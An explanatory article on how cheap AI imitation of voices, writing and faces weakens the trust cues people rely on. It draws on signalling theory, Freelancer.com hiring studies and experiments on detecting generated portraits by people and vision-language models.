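# How AI imitation weakens the cues people use to decide whom to trust

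## What is a trust cue, and when is it worth relying on?

A trust cue is an observable feature of a person or message, such as a face, a voice or a writing style, from which other people infer identity, competence, honesty or goodwill. People cannot observe those qualities directly and seldom have time to investigate them, so they rely on what they can see and hear. Psychologists, biologists and economists have studied such cues for decades, largely to explain why they are informative at all when a dishonest person would gain by copying them. The question became more important in practice in the 2020s, when generative AI systems began to produce convincing faces, voices and prose at very little cost.

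A phone call can contain half a dozen trust cues. A man answers the phone and hears his daughter crying. She calls him by a name that only she uses, mentions the trip she left on two days ago, and says she has driven into another car. Then a lawyer comes on the line, gives a case number, patiently explains the bail procedure, and asks for a transfer within the hour. The man may judge who is calling by the voice, the pet name, and the knowledge of the trip. He may judge whether the lawyer is competent by the case number and legal vocabulary, and whether the lawyer means well by his patience.

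The father probably uses a trust heuristic to turn each of these into a judgement. A trust heuristic is a quick rule such as "she sounds like my daughter, so she is". Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, draw on a long line of persuasion research which predicts that people rely on such rules when they lack the motivation or ability to examine a message closely. A frightened parent with an hour to act is in that position, and so is someone browsing the web. In a survey of 2,500 people that Liao and Sundar cite, respondents mentioned the look of a website's design more often than any other feature as a basis for trusting it.

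A cue to someone's identity, competence or goodwill need not be a cue to the other two. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, and that both qualities vary with the topic and the audience. A dealer may be an expert on Japanese prints and still be a poor adviser on the one she is selling. Identity works differently because it links a person to their record. If a father knows that a caller is his daughter, he can draw on twenty years of evidence about her honesty and hardly needs the other cues, so an impostor who can fake her identity needs to fake little else.

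### Cue validity and cue use

The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed the standard picture of such inferences, the lens model, in the mid-twentieth century. The Brunswik Society (2025) explains it as a diagram with the cues in the middle. On the left is what the person wants to know but cannot observe, such as tomorrow's temperature or a caller's honesty, and on the right is the person's judgement. The lines from the cues to the left show how strongly each cue is actually associated with the hidden quality, which is its cue validity. The lines to the right show how strongly each cue influences the judgement, which is cue use. The two can differ, since people can ignore a good cue or rely heavily on a worthless one.

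Later researchers turned the diagram into an equation. Leaving out a residual term that is usually small, it reads:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judgements and the truth. Rₑ is how well the best weighted combination of the cues predicts the truth. Rₛ is how consistently the judge applies their own weights, and G is how closely those weights match the best ones. Since G and Rₛ cannot exceed 1, accuracy cannot exceed Rₑ. If the best combination of cues correlates with honesty at only 0.2, even a flawless judge who uses nothing else will do no better than 0.2.

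Faces are the usual example of an unreliable trust cue. Todorov, Olivola and colleagues (2015) report that people form an impression of a face after seeing it for as little as 34 milliseconds, and that the impression stops changing after 200 milliseconds of looking. People also largely agree about which faces look trustworthy, but that doesn't mean they are right. Rule and colleagues (2013) found that observers' impressions of extraversion from students' faces were somewhat related to how extraverted the students said they were, but found no relation between impressions of trustworthiness and whether the students had cheated.

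Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, tested this with real money in Zurich. In their trust game, one player holds 12 Swiss francs and may send 10 of them to a second player. The experimenters triple the money sent, and the second player decides how much of the 30 francs to return. The researchers photographed 31 people who had played the second role, then showed the photographs to 56 students, who decided in each case whether to send the money. The odds of sending it rose by a factor of 2.37 when a student rated a face one standard deviation more trustworthy, but by only 1.05, statistically indistinguishable from no effect, when the person actually was that much more trustworthy. Over the 31 rounds, the students earned 257 francs on average. They would have earned about 260 by trusting at random and 310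 by trusting nobody. In a second experiment, the researchers paid 266 students for accurate predictions, and those students did no better.

The wider literature finds slightly more accuracy in judgments from faces than the Zurich experiments did. Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, pooled the existing studies and found a correlation of 0.14 between how trustworthy people look and how trustworthy they are, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation. A separate analysis of individual perceivers' accuracy gave 0.27. Perceivers judged aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness better than honesty or the repayment of money, which may partly explain why the Zurich experiments found nothing. Foo and colleagues thought this level of accuracy was unlikely to be useful in practice. The result concerns still faces and doesn't necessarily apply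 to other impressions of strangers. Siuda, Schloesser and Fetchenhauer (2022), in *Do We Know Whom to Trust?*, found little evidence of accuracy from neutral photographs but better accuracy when the two people interact.

People mostly stop relying on faces when they have better information. *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* (2012) found that players invested 42% more in partners with trustworthy-looking features when they knew nothing else about them. The difference fell to 6% when players also knew how their partners had behaved in the past.

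People may likewise fail to detect lies because they attend to the wrong behaviour, or because liars' behaviour gives little away. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, used the lens model to compare these explanations and favoured the second. In the equation, G is high and Rₑ is low, so teaching people to watch for different mannerisms would not help much.

### How far one cue should shift a belief

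Correlations are useful to a researcher comparing hundreds of faces, but a father judging one caller needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a cue appears when the inferred quality is present than when it is absent. Suppose 90% of honest callers use the right pet name and 10% of impostors do, which gives a ratio of 9. If 5% of callers are impostors, then out of 1,000 callers, 855 of the 950 honest ones use the name, and so do 5 of the 50 impostors. Of the 860 callers who use the name, 5 are impostors, or about 0.6%. In general, the odds after hearing the cue equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio, so here the odds that the caller is honest rise from 19 to 1 to 171 to 1.

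The absence of a good cue is informative too. In the same example, 140 callers don't use the name and 45 of them are impostors, so not hearing it raises the chance of fraud from 5% to 32%. A ratio of 1 means that honest callers and impostors show the cue equally often, so hearing it shouldn't change the estimated chance of fraud. The ratio for faces is close to 1. Jaeger and colleagues put the accuracy of judging trustworthiness from faces at about 55% in the more favourable earlier studies, where guessing gives 50%. If that figure is the same for trustworthy and untrustworthy people, the ratio is 55 to 45, or about 1.2, and a trustworthy-looking face would lower a 5% chance of dishonesty to roughly 4%.

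The starting odds should come from the right group of cases. Perhaps one caller in twenty is an impostor, but the share may be far higher among callers who want money within the hour. If it is one in two, the same pet name leaves a 10% chance of fraud. Also, the ratios for different cues can be multiplied only if the cues are independent. Two independent cues with a ratio of 9 each give a combined ratio of 81. But if both cues come from the same hacked account, an impostor who has the first will almost always have the second, so the second adds almost nothing.

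### What keeps a cue valid

A ratio of 9 describes how honest callers and impostors currently behave, and impostors have every reason to change their behavior. Jaeger and colleagues describe this objection to the idea that faces reveal character: if a feature reliably marked trustworthy people, selfish people who had it would get the benefits of trust without being trustworthy themselves, and it would soon stop being reliable. A cue can therefore stay valid only if something holds imitators back.

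One such thing is cost. The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued in 1975 that an extravagant ornament like the peacock's tail can be reliable evidence of a bird's condition because a weak bird could not bear the burden of carrying it. The economist Michael Spence had made a related argument in 1973: a degree can be evidence of ability to employers even if the courses teach nothing useful, provided that able students find it easier to earn. These are costly signals, which are informative because they cost more to produce for those who lack the quality they indicate. A fee that honest and dishonest people can pay with equal ease does not distinguish between them. Liao and Sundar want the makers of AI systems to adopt what they call expensive trustworthiness cues as a collective guard against deception, but those cues have to be more expensive for the makers of bad systems.

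Other cues are valid because of a physical link to their source. The size and shape of a person's throat, mouth and nose give their voice its sound, so a father who recognises his daughter's voice is in effect taking a rough measurement of her body. Until recently, only a gifted mimic or a recording could produce that voice without her speaking. However, a physical link makes a cue reliable only for the inference that the link supports. *Unfakeable Facial Configurations* argues that features people cannot alter are more likely to be reliable than hairstyles or glasses. That is reasonable where a feature already has some validity as a cue, but bone structure predicts honesty poorly even though it is very hard to fake.

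The risk of being caught also discourages lying. Sperber and colleagues point out that when people deal with each other repeatedly, a lie that benefits the liar today may do them more harm over the years by damaging their reputation. A daughter who invented a car accident would have to face her father afterwards, but a stranger imitating her voice would not. The plea is therefore good evidence only if the father can be sure it comes from her.

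### Constant vigilance or trust by default

Researchers disagree about how closely people check what they hear. Sperber and colleagues claim that humans have mental mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, which they use to check both what they are told and who is telling them for reasons to doubt. According to Levine's *Truth-Default Theory* (2014), people passively presume honesty and usually don't consider deceit until something triggers the thought, such as an apparent motive to lie, a contradiction, a clash with known facts, a shifty manner or a warning from a third party. A strong enough trigger makes them suspicious, but they conclude that someone is lying only if further evidence passes a second, higher threshold. Otherwise, they go back to presuming honesty.

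Both sides think that most communication is honest, that believing it is usually sensible, and that people are bad at spotting liars from their manner. They disagree about what happens before suspicion arises. Sperber and colleagues ask how anyone could recognise the circumstances that call for vigilance without already being vigilant. They compare conversation to walking through a crowd, where people trust one another not to collide but still monitor everyone's path without noticing.

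Sperber and colleagues also dispute the experiments behind the idea of automatic belief. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people invented facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. Participants distracted at that moment tended to remember the false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that people could infer nothing from the falsity of such a sentence, so they had no reason to take note of it. When other researchers used statements whose falsity mattered, such as one about whether Patrick is a good father, automatic acceptance disappeared.

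Levine's best evidence on this point comes from a study by David Clare, who asked people to list their thoughts after hearing true and false messages. When nobody had raised the subject of lying, fewer than 5% mentioned honesty or deception. This is good evidence about conscious thought, but it does not rule out the low-level monitoring that Sperber and colleagues describe, since they expect most of it to be unconscious. To separate the two accounts, an experiment would have to measure checking without asking people about it. Street interprets the same bias towards belief differently, as an adaptive guess in which people who lack good cues in the case before them fall back on what is usually true.

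The two theories also disagree about what keeps people honest. Sperber and colleagues think listeners' vigilance is partly responsible, because it leaves fewer occasions on which a lie would succeed. Levine thinks deterrence is more efficient than detection, and notes that parents, religions and legal systems everywhere forbid deceit. He adds that people usually discover lies well after the event, through evidence or a confession. Under either theory, the father on the phone has little to check against during the call except the cues the caller supplies, whether he checks all the time or only once the request for money has made him uneasy.

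### Sensitivity and response criterion

Someone who doubts more callers will catch more impostors, and this can look like skill. Researchers who study detection therefore report two numbers. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well an observer tells real from artificial, whichever answer they lean towards. The response criterion (c) measures how readily they answer "artificial". Researchers calculate both from the share of artificial items the observer calls artificial (hits) and the share of real items the observer calls artificial (false alarms). They convert each share into standard-deviation units on a bell curve, written z. Then d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms), and c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]. A d′ of zero means the observer cannot tell real from artificial, and a negative c means they lean towards "artificial".

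Suppose a listener calls 70% of cloned voices and 30% of real ones artificial. Her d′ is 1.05 and her c is zero. After reading a news story about voice fraud, she calls 85% of the clones and 50% of the real voices artificial. Her d′ is now 1.04, almost unchanged, but her c has fallen to −0.52. The story has made her more suspicious, but no better at telling cloned voices from real ones.

The truth bias that Levine describes is this kind of leaning, towards belief. It explains why people in lie-detection experiments judge truths more accurately than lies, while their overall accuracy stays near 54%. Whether a leaning does harm depends on how common deception is. If 50 of every 1,000 calls are fakes, the listener catches seven or eight more of them with her new suspicion, but she also doubts another 190 genuine callers.

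## What happens to a cue when AI makes it cheap to produce?

The pet name in the father's phone call had a likelihood ratio of 9 because 90% of honest callers used it and only 10% of impostors did. Suppose impostors can now use AI tools to search leaked messages and social media posts for such details, so that 85% of them use the name, while honest callers behave as before. The ratio falls to 90/85, or about 1.06. Out of 1,000 callers, 855 of the 950 honest ones and 42 or 43 of the 50 impostors use the name. The chance that a caller who uses it is an impostor therefore rises from about 0.6% to 4.7%, almost the 5% the father started with before hearing the name.

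Not hearing the name is also a weaker sign of fraud now. It used to raise the chance of fraud to 32%, but now raises it only to about 7%. The change matters most where impostors are common. If half of the callers are impostors, the chance of fraud after hearing the name has risen from 10% to 49%.

A father can't detect any of this from the call, because the name sounds the same as it always did. In lens model terms, cue validity has fallen but cue use has not. If he still reasons with the old ratio, he puts the risk at 0.6% when it is about eight times that. He can find out only from something outside the call, such as a news story or losing his money.

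When imitation costs less, it can also attract more imitators. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, calls the falling cost of convincing fakes "cost collapse" and argues that it increases the number of people able to deceive others. If the number of impostors tripled to 150 and the ratio stayed at 9, about 1.7% of callers who used the name would be impostors. If the ratio also fell to 1.06, the share would be 13%.

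These numbers are invented, but researchers have measured a cue's loss of value in hiring, where online marketplaces record both what applicants write and what employers do next.

### Spence's model with a cheaper letter

Spence's signaling model shows why a cover letter that is easier to write can be less useful to an employer. Suppose a letter tailored to the job takes an able applicant one hour and a weak applicant four, and either would work up to three hours for the better chance of getting the job. Only able applicants will then write the letter, so an employer who assumes that everyone who sends one is able will be right, even if the letter contains no useful information about the applicant.

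AI then cuts the time to six minutes for both. Writing a letter now gives either applicant a net gain worth almost three hours of work, so they all write one. If half of the applicants are able, so are half of the letter writers, and the employer learns nothing from a letter. Because the letter doesn't set its writer apart, it is no longer worth three hours of work. People may still send one, because an application without a letter would look worse than the rest.

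The letter in this example no longer separates able applicants from weak ones because both can now write it with the same effort. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) point out in *Undermining Mental Proof* that if AI only halved the effort for both, some difference would remain, and the signal would keep some of its power. Here, an able applicant would need half an hour and a weak one two hours. The letter would still separate them if applicants were willing to spend up to one hour for a better chance of the job, but if they were willing to spend three, the weak applicants would write it too. The employer could ask for a letter twice as demanding, which would again take one hour and four hours. Applicants would then work as long as they did before AI, and the employer would learn no more than before.

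*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models companies that sell AI writing assistance to job applicants. AI saves weaker applicants more effort, so stronger ones may need a far more impressive application to stand apart, and the extra work can outweigh the time AI saves. The market as a whole can then be worse off than without AI, even though employers still identify every strong applicant. Sellers may profit from improving the tool for weaker applicants, because stronger ones then have to buy more assistance to stay ahead.

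### Tailored applications on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tests Spence's account on coding jobs at Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers post short remote tasks and workers reply with a price and a brief written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 fixed-price jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and 2.7 million applications. OpenAI released ChatGPT partway through that period, in November 2022. In April 2023 Freelancer.com added its own AI tool, which writes a proposal in one click from the job post and the worker's profile. Employers can't see whether a worker has used it.

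To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, grade proposals against the job posts on nine criteria. Five concerned the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal, and four concerned general qualities, such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific criteria counted double, and a proposal that the worker had copied almost word for word from an earlier one scored zero on those criteria. Total scores ranged from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other.

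The researchers measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the submission of the application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half. That is a short time, but the same worker wrote a more tailored proposal when they spent longer on it. Among workers who got the job, those who had spent longer on the application were also more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. Tailoring also predicted this outcome, but the relationship shrank by about 41% once the researchers accounted for effort. So the proposal was useful to employers largely because it reflected effort they could not observe directly.

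Employers acted as if they knew this, giving tailored proposals less weight after ChatGPT's release. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids averaged about $149. From late March 2024, the same advantage was worth about $15, or $11 once the researchers accounted for use of the platform's AI tool. The cue had therefore lost roughly half its value to applicants.

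Tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job with a five-star rating. Effort still predicted this almost as strongly as before, but employers could no longer infer effort from the proposal. Proposals written with the AI tool scored 11.9 for tailoring on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT, and among the AI-written proposals, those that took more time scored slightly lower.

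The cue failed even though the proposals' scores were more spread out than before. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they had less reason to care about the difference.

AI was not the only thing that changed between the two periods being compared. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and the share from workers who had never had a job on the site rose from 13% to 21%. But the timing points to AI, because the advantage of a tailored proposal was fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared, then began to fall, and fell further after the platform introduced its tool.

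### What the loss did to hiring

Galdin and Silbert built a model of the whole market to estimate who gains and who loses when written proposals no longer help employers judge applicants. Each worker has an ability and a cost of doing the job, neither of which employers can see, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. More effort tends to produce a more tailored proposal, and that effort comes more easily to abler workers. Employers see the price, the proposal, and facts such as the worker's reputation and country, and hire the applicant who seems the best value.

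The researchers fitted this model to the data from before ChatGPT. They estimated that tailoring had a correlation of 0.55 with ability, while the other facts on display explained only about 3% of its variation. They also found that more able workers tended to have somewhat higher costs, which made it hard for them to win jobs by cutting their prices.

They then simulated the same market without informative proposals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. Workers were 4% worse off, even counting the time they saved on writing, while employers gained slightly because lower wages more than made up for hiring less able workers. Total surplus, the combined gains of both sides, fell by 1%.

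All these figures come from a simulation based on data from before ChatGPT. They describe a market in which the cue has been lost completely, whereas tailoring still carried some weight in the real market in 2024. The simulation also leaves out everything else AI might do, such as making weak programmers better at the job.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) uses data on 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs on the same platform between January and September 2023. It measures tailoring by how closely the distinctive words in a cover letter matched those in the job post. Only workers on certain paid plans had the AI tool, which allowed a comparison between workers with and without access. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers who had previously written generic letters benefited most from access.

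After the launch, the relationship between tailoring and callbacks, in which an employer contacts an applicant for a private chat, weakened by 52%. The relationship between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted tailoring more than new employers did. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool's help, but it also weakened by 36% for letters from workers who had not used the tool. Some of these workers may have used ChatGPT instead, but we would also expect this result if employers cannot tell who wrote a letter, since workers who still spend an hour tailoring their own would get less credit for it now that others don't have to.

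Employers turned to work histories, and the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew 22% stronger. The market as a whole changed little.

| Outcome | Galdin and Silbert: simulated loss of all signalling | Cui and colleagues: observed up to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs filled | Down 1.5% | No clear change |
| Average wage | Down 5% | No clear change |
| Share of jobs completed | Not simulated | No clear change |
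| Hiring of the ablest fifth | Down 19% | Not measured |

Both sets of results could be right. Cui and colleagues had no measure of the hired workers' ability, and employers can fill as many jobs as before with less able workers. Their data also end five months after the tool arrived. Cui and colleagues suggest that work histories partly made up for the lost information, but this is hard to reconcile with the estimate that such facts explain only 3% of the variation in ability.

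The evidence on wages is also unclear. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average winning bid fell from $113 to $108, close to the simulated decline, but the average of all bids fell by about as much. It is well established that letters have become less informative. Harm to the quality of hiring is plausible, but so far the evidence for it comes mainly from the model.

### When AI makes a cue more informative

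Experiments can show directly whether readers judge writers correctly, because the experimenter knows who the experts are. For *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2026), Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright asked 343 people in spring and summer 2023 to write job applications or start-up pitches. Each person wrote in one field where they had experience and one where they had none, first unaided and then with permission to use ChatGPT. Another 801 people with relevant hiring or investing experience estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert, knowing which texts ChatGPT might have improved.

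Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9% and their demand for costlier evidence, such as a background check or market research, by 6% to 9%. The effect is modest, partly because these short pitches were weak cues to begin with. Across all the pitches, evaluators rated the chance of expertise above 60% for 36% of experts' pitches and 32% of non-experts' pitches, a likelihood ratio of about 1.15.

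Writers from countries where English is not the main language were an exception to the average result. Among them, ChatGPT improved the experts' pitches more than the non-experts', and evaluators became more accurate. Before they had the results, the researchers had suggested a possible reason, which was that someone who has spent a career in education knows the English names of the software and can steer the chatbot, even if their general English is poor. In their model, AI makes a cue less informative when it helps experts and non-experts by similar amounts, or helps non-experts somewhat more, and more informative when it helps experts much more. A newer chatbot could shift that balance in either direction, so the results for the ChatGPT of 2023 don't show how today's systems affect such pitches.

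Skill with AI may also have nothing to do with skill at the job. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, give the example of surgeons with similar qualifications, some of whom are better at polishing a résumé with AI. An employer who sees an impressive application cannot tell whether it reflects a good surgeon or a good user of AI. Qian and Yu count applicants' wasted effort against a hiring rule, and prove that as applicants differ more in their skill with AI, the best rule comes ever closer to ignoring the application and choosing on credentials and work history alone.

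The proof assumes that, among people with the same credentials, skill at polishing an application is unrelated to skill at the job. Qian and Yu acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker applicants most, which suggests that the two may be related. Even under their assumption, they find some use for applications. An employer can accept people with strong credentials directly and let some of the others submit a written application, judged by a very high standard. Few will meet that standard, but those who do may be better than the people with the weakest credentials whom the employer would otherwise have accepted.

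Applicants could also gain an advantage from their choice of AI tool when software reads the applications. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that the evaluators' preference for certain models does not depend on the candidate's quality.

### How easier thinking can make cooperation harder

Job applications are one case of a wider problem. Wojtowicz and DeDeo use "mental proof" to mean an action people take to show others something about their own minds, such as what they know, value or intend. People need such proofs when their word alone would not be convincing, because a liar would say the same thing. They need them most when they have no shared history and no contract or court to rely on. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that AI undermines mental proofs by making mental work easier, because that work made the proofs convincing.

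A costly signal is one way to provide mental proof. In the letter example, the effort differed between able and weak applicants. Wojtowicz and DeDeo add the case where the effort is the same for everyone but the benefit differs. Suppose a letter takes any applicant an hour. Someone who wants the job enough to give up three hours for it will write, but someone who would give up only half an hour will not. The letter is then evidence of interest, which matters to an employer who fears that a new recruit will soon leave. If AI cuts the time to six minutes, both applicants will write, and the letter will no longer distinguish them. Attention works well as a costly signal because it is limited, and time spent thinking about one employer or friend can't be spent on another.

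The other way to show knowledge is to do something that would be very difficult without it. Computer scientists study formal versions of this, called proofs of knowledge. A sound proof always lets someone with the knowledge convince the examiner, and almost never lets someone without it do so. Oral exams and technical interviews work similarly, because the examiner chooses questions that the candidate could not have prepared for one by one. If a candidate can pass the questions to an AI chatbot and repeat its answers, doing well no longer shows that the candidate has the knowledge.

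A sincere apology relies on both understanding and effort. The person apologising has to describe what they did, recognise the harm and admit that they broke a rule they ought to have kept. Doing this accurately shows that they understand what went wrong, and the effort shows that they value the relationship. An apology fails if it misunderstands the offence, however long it took to write, and even an accurate one can fail if it seems to have taken no effort. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite 2023 experiments by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling and grammar did not have this effect. This fits the theory, since the writer still has to do all the thinking about the other person.

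Losing a cue is likely to hurt some people more than others. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe a student in a poor country without a working system of academic credentials. A thoughtful email to a busy professor could once show the student's ability and motivation, and might lead to advice or training. If anyone can produce such an email with a short prompt, the professor has less reason to answer, but a student at a famous university can still point to the university. Cui and colleagues raise a similar concern about Freelancer.com, where greater reliance on reputation could favour established workers over newcomers.

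*Undermining Mental Proof* is a theoretical paper and does not measure how often cooperation fails for this reason. It also grants that losing a signal can be a gain. When Spence introduced his model, he noted that signalling can be wasteful. In the letter example, AI saves every able applicant 54 minutes. If the employer can learn the same thing from a short test that the applicant would have taken anyway, nobody loses anything of value. The result depends on what replaces the letter and whether people without credentials or connections can use it.

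### When a cue survives

A cue can remain useful after AI makes it easier to produce if honest people still find it easier to produce than dishonest people do. Vaccari assumes that this holds for a supervised work trial, where able applicants have a larger advantage than they do in writing a letter. In the model, able applicants rely on the trial first and add a more impressive letter only if the trial is too short to deter imitators. The assumption is reasonable where the supervisor can see who is doing the work. Nobody supervises a take-home assignment, so an employer who has replaced the cover letter with one may still be unable to tell able applicants from imitators.

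A cue can also survive because it depends on something AI cannot copy. A chatbot can describe ten successful projects, but it cannot by itself add ten satisfied customers to a marketplace's records. This is probably why employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to reputation after letters became easy to write. But as with bone structure and honesty, a cue that is hard to fake may still be a poor guide to the quality people care about. A long work history shows that earlier customers were content, but if Galdin and Silbert's estimates are right, it gives an employer little help in identifying the ablest applicants.

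A penalty can still keep people honest when imitation is easy and accurate. In the letter example, a weak applicant gains 2.9 hours by sending a six-minute letter. If employers catch three in ten of those who claim skills they lack, the penalty must be equivalent to losing almost ten hours' work before the false claim stops being worthwhile. The penalty has to be for the false claim, because a penalty for using AI would affect able and weak applicants alike and discourage honest ones who use AI to explain what they can do. It also has to reach the person responsible. A bad review, for example, does little to deter a freelancer who can open a new account.

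## Can people still tell a real face from a generated one?

A freelancer who opens a new account to escape a bad review also needs a new profile photo. Freely available software can generate a face that belongs to no real person. The best-known early program, StyleGAN2, is a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one neural network produces images, a second learns to tell them from real photographs, and each improves in response to the other.

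In 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid tested whether people could tell StyleGAN2 faces from photographs of real people. According to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*, participants could hardly tell them apart and rated the generated faces as more trustworthy. In 2023, Miller and colleagues found that people judged some generated faces, especially White ones, to be human more often than they did real faces. Their explanation, according to *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, is that generated faces look more average and familiar than real ones, and are less memorable. If so, viewers who look for something odd would tend to suspect the real faces.

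Researchers have since pooled many such experiments. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers on artificial images, video, audio and text. Its preprint, *As good as chance*, reports an average accuracy of 55.5%, with an uncertainty range of 48.9% to 62.1% that includes the 50% expected from guessing. For images alone, the average was 53%. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces and found 56.1% accuracy, which was statistically distinguishable from chance.

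The two averages are almost the same, and neither would be much use to someone checking a profile. If viewers are right about 56% of real faces and 56% of generated ones, they call generated faces artificial only about 1.3 times as often as real ones. But Stockner and colleagues found that results varied widely between studies, and some recent ones are far from the average.

### Why one experiment finds 85% and another 54%

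Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* that 1,664 adults correctly judged whether portraits were real or artificial 85% of the time on average, and at least half of them scored 90% or better. They tested participants between August 2025 and January 2026, showing each one ten real and ten artificial portraits. They had made the artificial portraits in July 2025, using either ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3 both to write a prompt that would recreate a real photograph as closely as possible and to generate a new image from that prompt.

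Accuracy fell with age, by about six percentage points per decade on phones and about two on computers, although few older people used a computer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* and put accuracy at 88.5% for people in their twenties and 65.9% for those in their sixties. More than three quarters of the participants were under 40. If the five age groups had been weighted equally, average accuracy would have been about 79%.

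Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, got a very different result from a similar test. The 165 users also judged 20 images at a time, but averaged only 54% correct. They called 52% of the artificial images artificial, but also 44% of the real ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, compared with about 5.9 in Kim and Kim's data.

Pavão made the test difficult on purpose by running each prompt several times in the image generator Midjourney v7 and keeping the most realistic results. Kim and Kim used one artificial version of each photograph from each program. Even among Pavão's images, accuracy ranged from 26% to 87%, so the choice of images can easily change the average.

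How well people spot a generated face also depends on which generator made it. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 524 people to see faces from one of five generators. Before any training, people who saw one image at a time were right about 57% of the time with StyleGAN2, 65% with its successor StyleGAN3, 71% with a later GAN, 78% with OpenAI's image generator (used through GPT-5), and 89% with Stable Diffusion 3.5.

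The newer programs therefore produced images that were easier to identify as fake. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the images' polished, idealised look, which a viewer can notice at a glance. StyleGAN2's mistakes are smaller and more local, such as earrings that don't match. Many of the studies in which people did poorly used StyleGAN2 faces, including some recent ones. In *Is this real?* (2026), for example, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues showed StyleGAN2 faces to 2,203 students, who judged only 31% of the faces to be fake.

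The rise from 54% or 56% to 85% is therefore not evidence that people have learned to spot generated faces. Kim and Kim suggest that growing exposure may have helped, but say their experiment cannot show this. Their results for ChatGPT-4o portraits, about 80% on phones, are close to Guo and colleagues' results for OpenAI's later generator.

Practice may explain some of the gap between the two studies. Kim and Kim gave each participant four practice portraits with the answers, including one from each generator. But Pavão's users improved little when they repeated the test. Differences between the participants probably explain less, since both studies recruited volunteers online, and Pavão thought that the users were, if anything, more familiar with AI than the general public. Pavão's users did better when they took longer, and their quick answers were about as accurate as guessing.

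More thorough training does help. Guo and colleagues showed some participants a short video and practice questions about the typical faults of the generator they faced. Accuracy on single images rose from 82% to 94% for the OpenAI generator and from 58% to 68% for StyleGAN2. They found no significant decline five months later among the 342 people who returned. But viewers outside an experiment aren't told which generator to prepare for, and general training on all five generators lowered accuracy on Stable Diffusion images from 88% to 81%, perhaps because it directed attention to faults those images seldom have.

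An impostor, however, can choose both the generator and the image. Pavão points out that people who post artificial portraits usually pick the most realistic ones. A fraudster needs only one good profile picture and can discard the rest, so the deliberately difficult test is probably the better guide to fraud. Kim and Kim's result applies better to portraits that nobody has selected so carefully. Knowing the person may not help either, according to *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025).

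### AI models as judges of portraits

Kim and colleagues gave Kim and Kim's test to 19 vision–language models, which take both images and text as input. Each model first saw four labelled practice portraits, as the human participants had, and then judged 198 others one at a time. In June 2026, the best of 14 models scored 87.1%, about the same as people in their twenties and thirties. About four weeks later, the researchers tested five newer models, and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties.

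The overall scores conceal large differences in the kind of mistakes the models made:

| Judge | Real portraits accepted | Artificial portraits caught | Overall score | Response criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults of all ages | 85.7% | 84.7% | 85.2% | About 0 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 98.5% | 87.1% | 92.8% | +0.44 |
| claude-fable-5 | 77.3% | 100% | 88.6% | −0.97 |
| claude-opus-4.8 | 31.8% | 96.2% | 64.0% | −1.10 |
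| llama-4-maverick | 98.5% | 18.2% | 58.3% | +1.45 |

Anthropic's claude-fable-5 caught every artificial portrait, but its response criterion shows that it leaned strongly towards answering "artificial". It rejected 15 of the 66 real photographs, so it scored no better overall than people in their twenties. Its d′, which measures the ability to tell real from artificial separately from that bias, was 3.41, compared with 3.13 for gpt-5.6-sol and 2.33 for those people. With the same d′ and no bias, it would have been right about 96% of the time.

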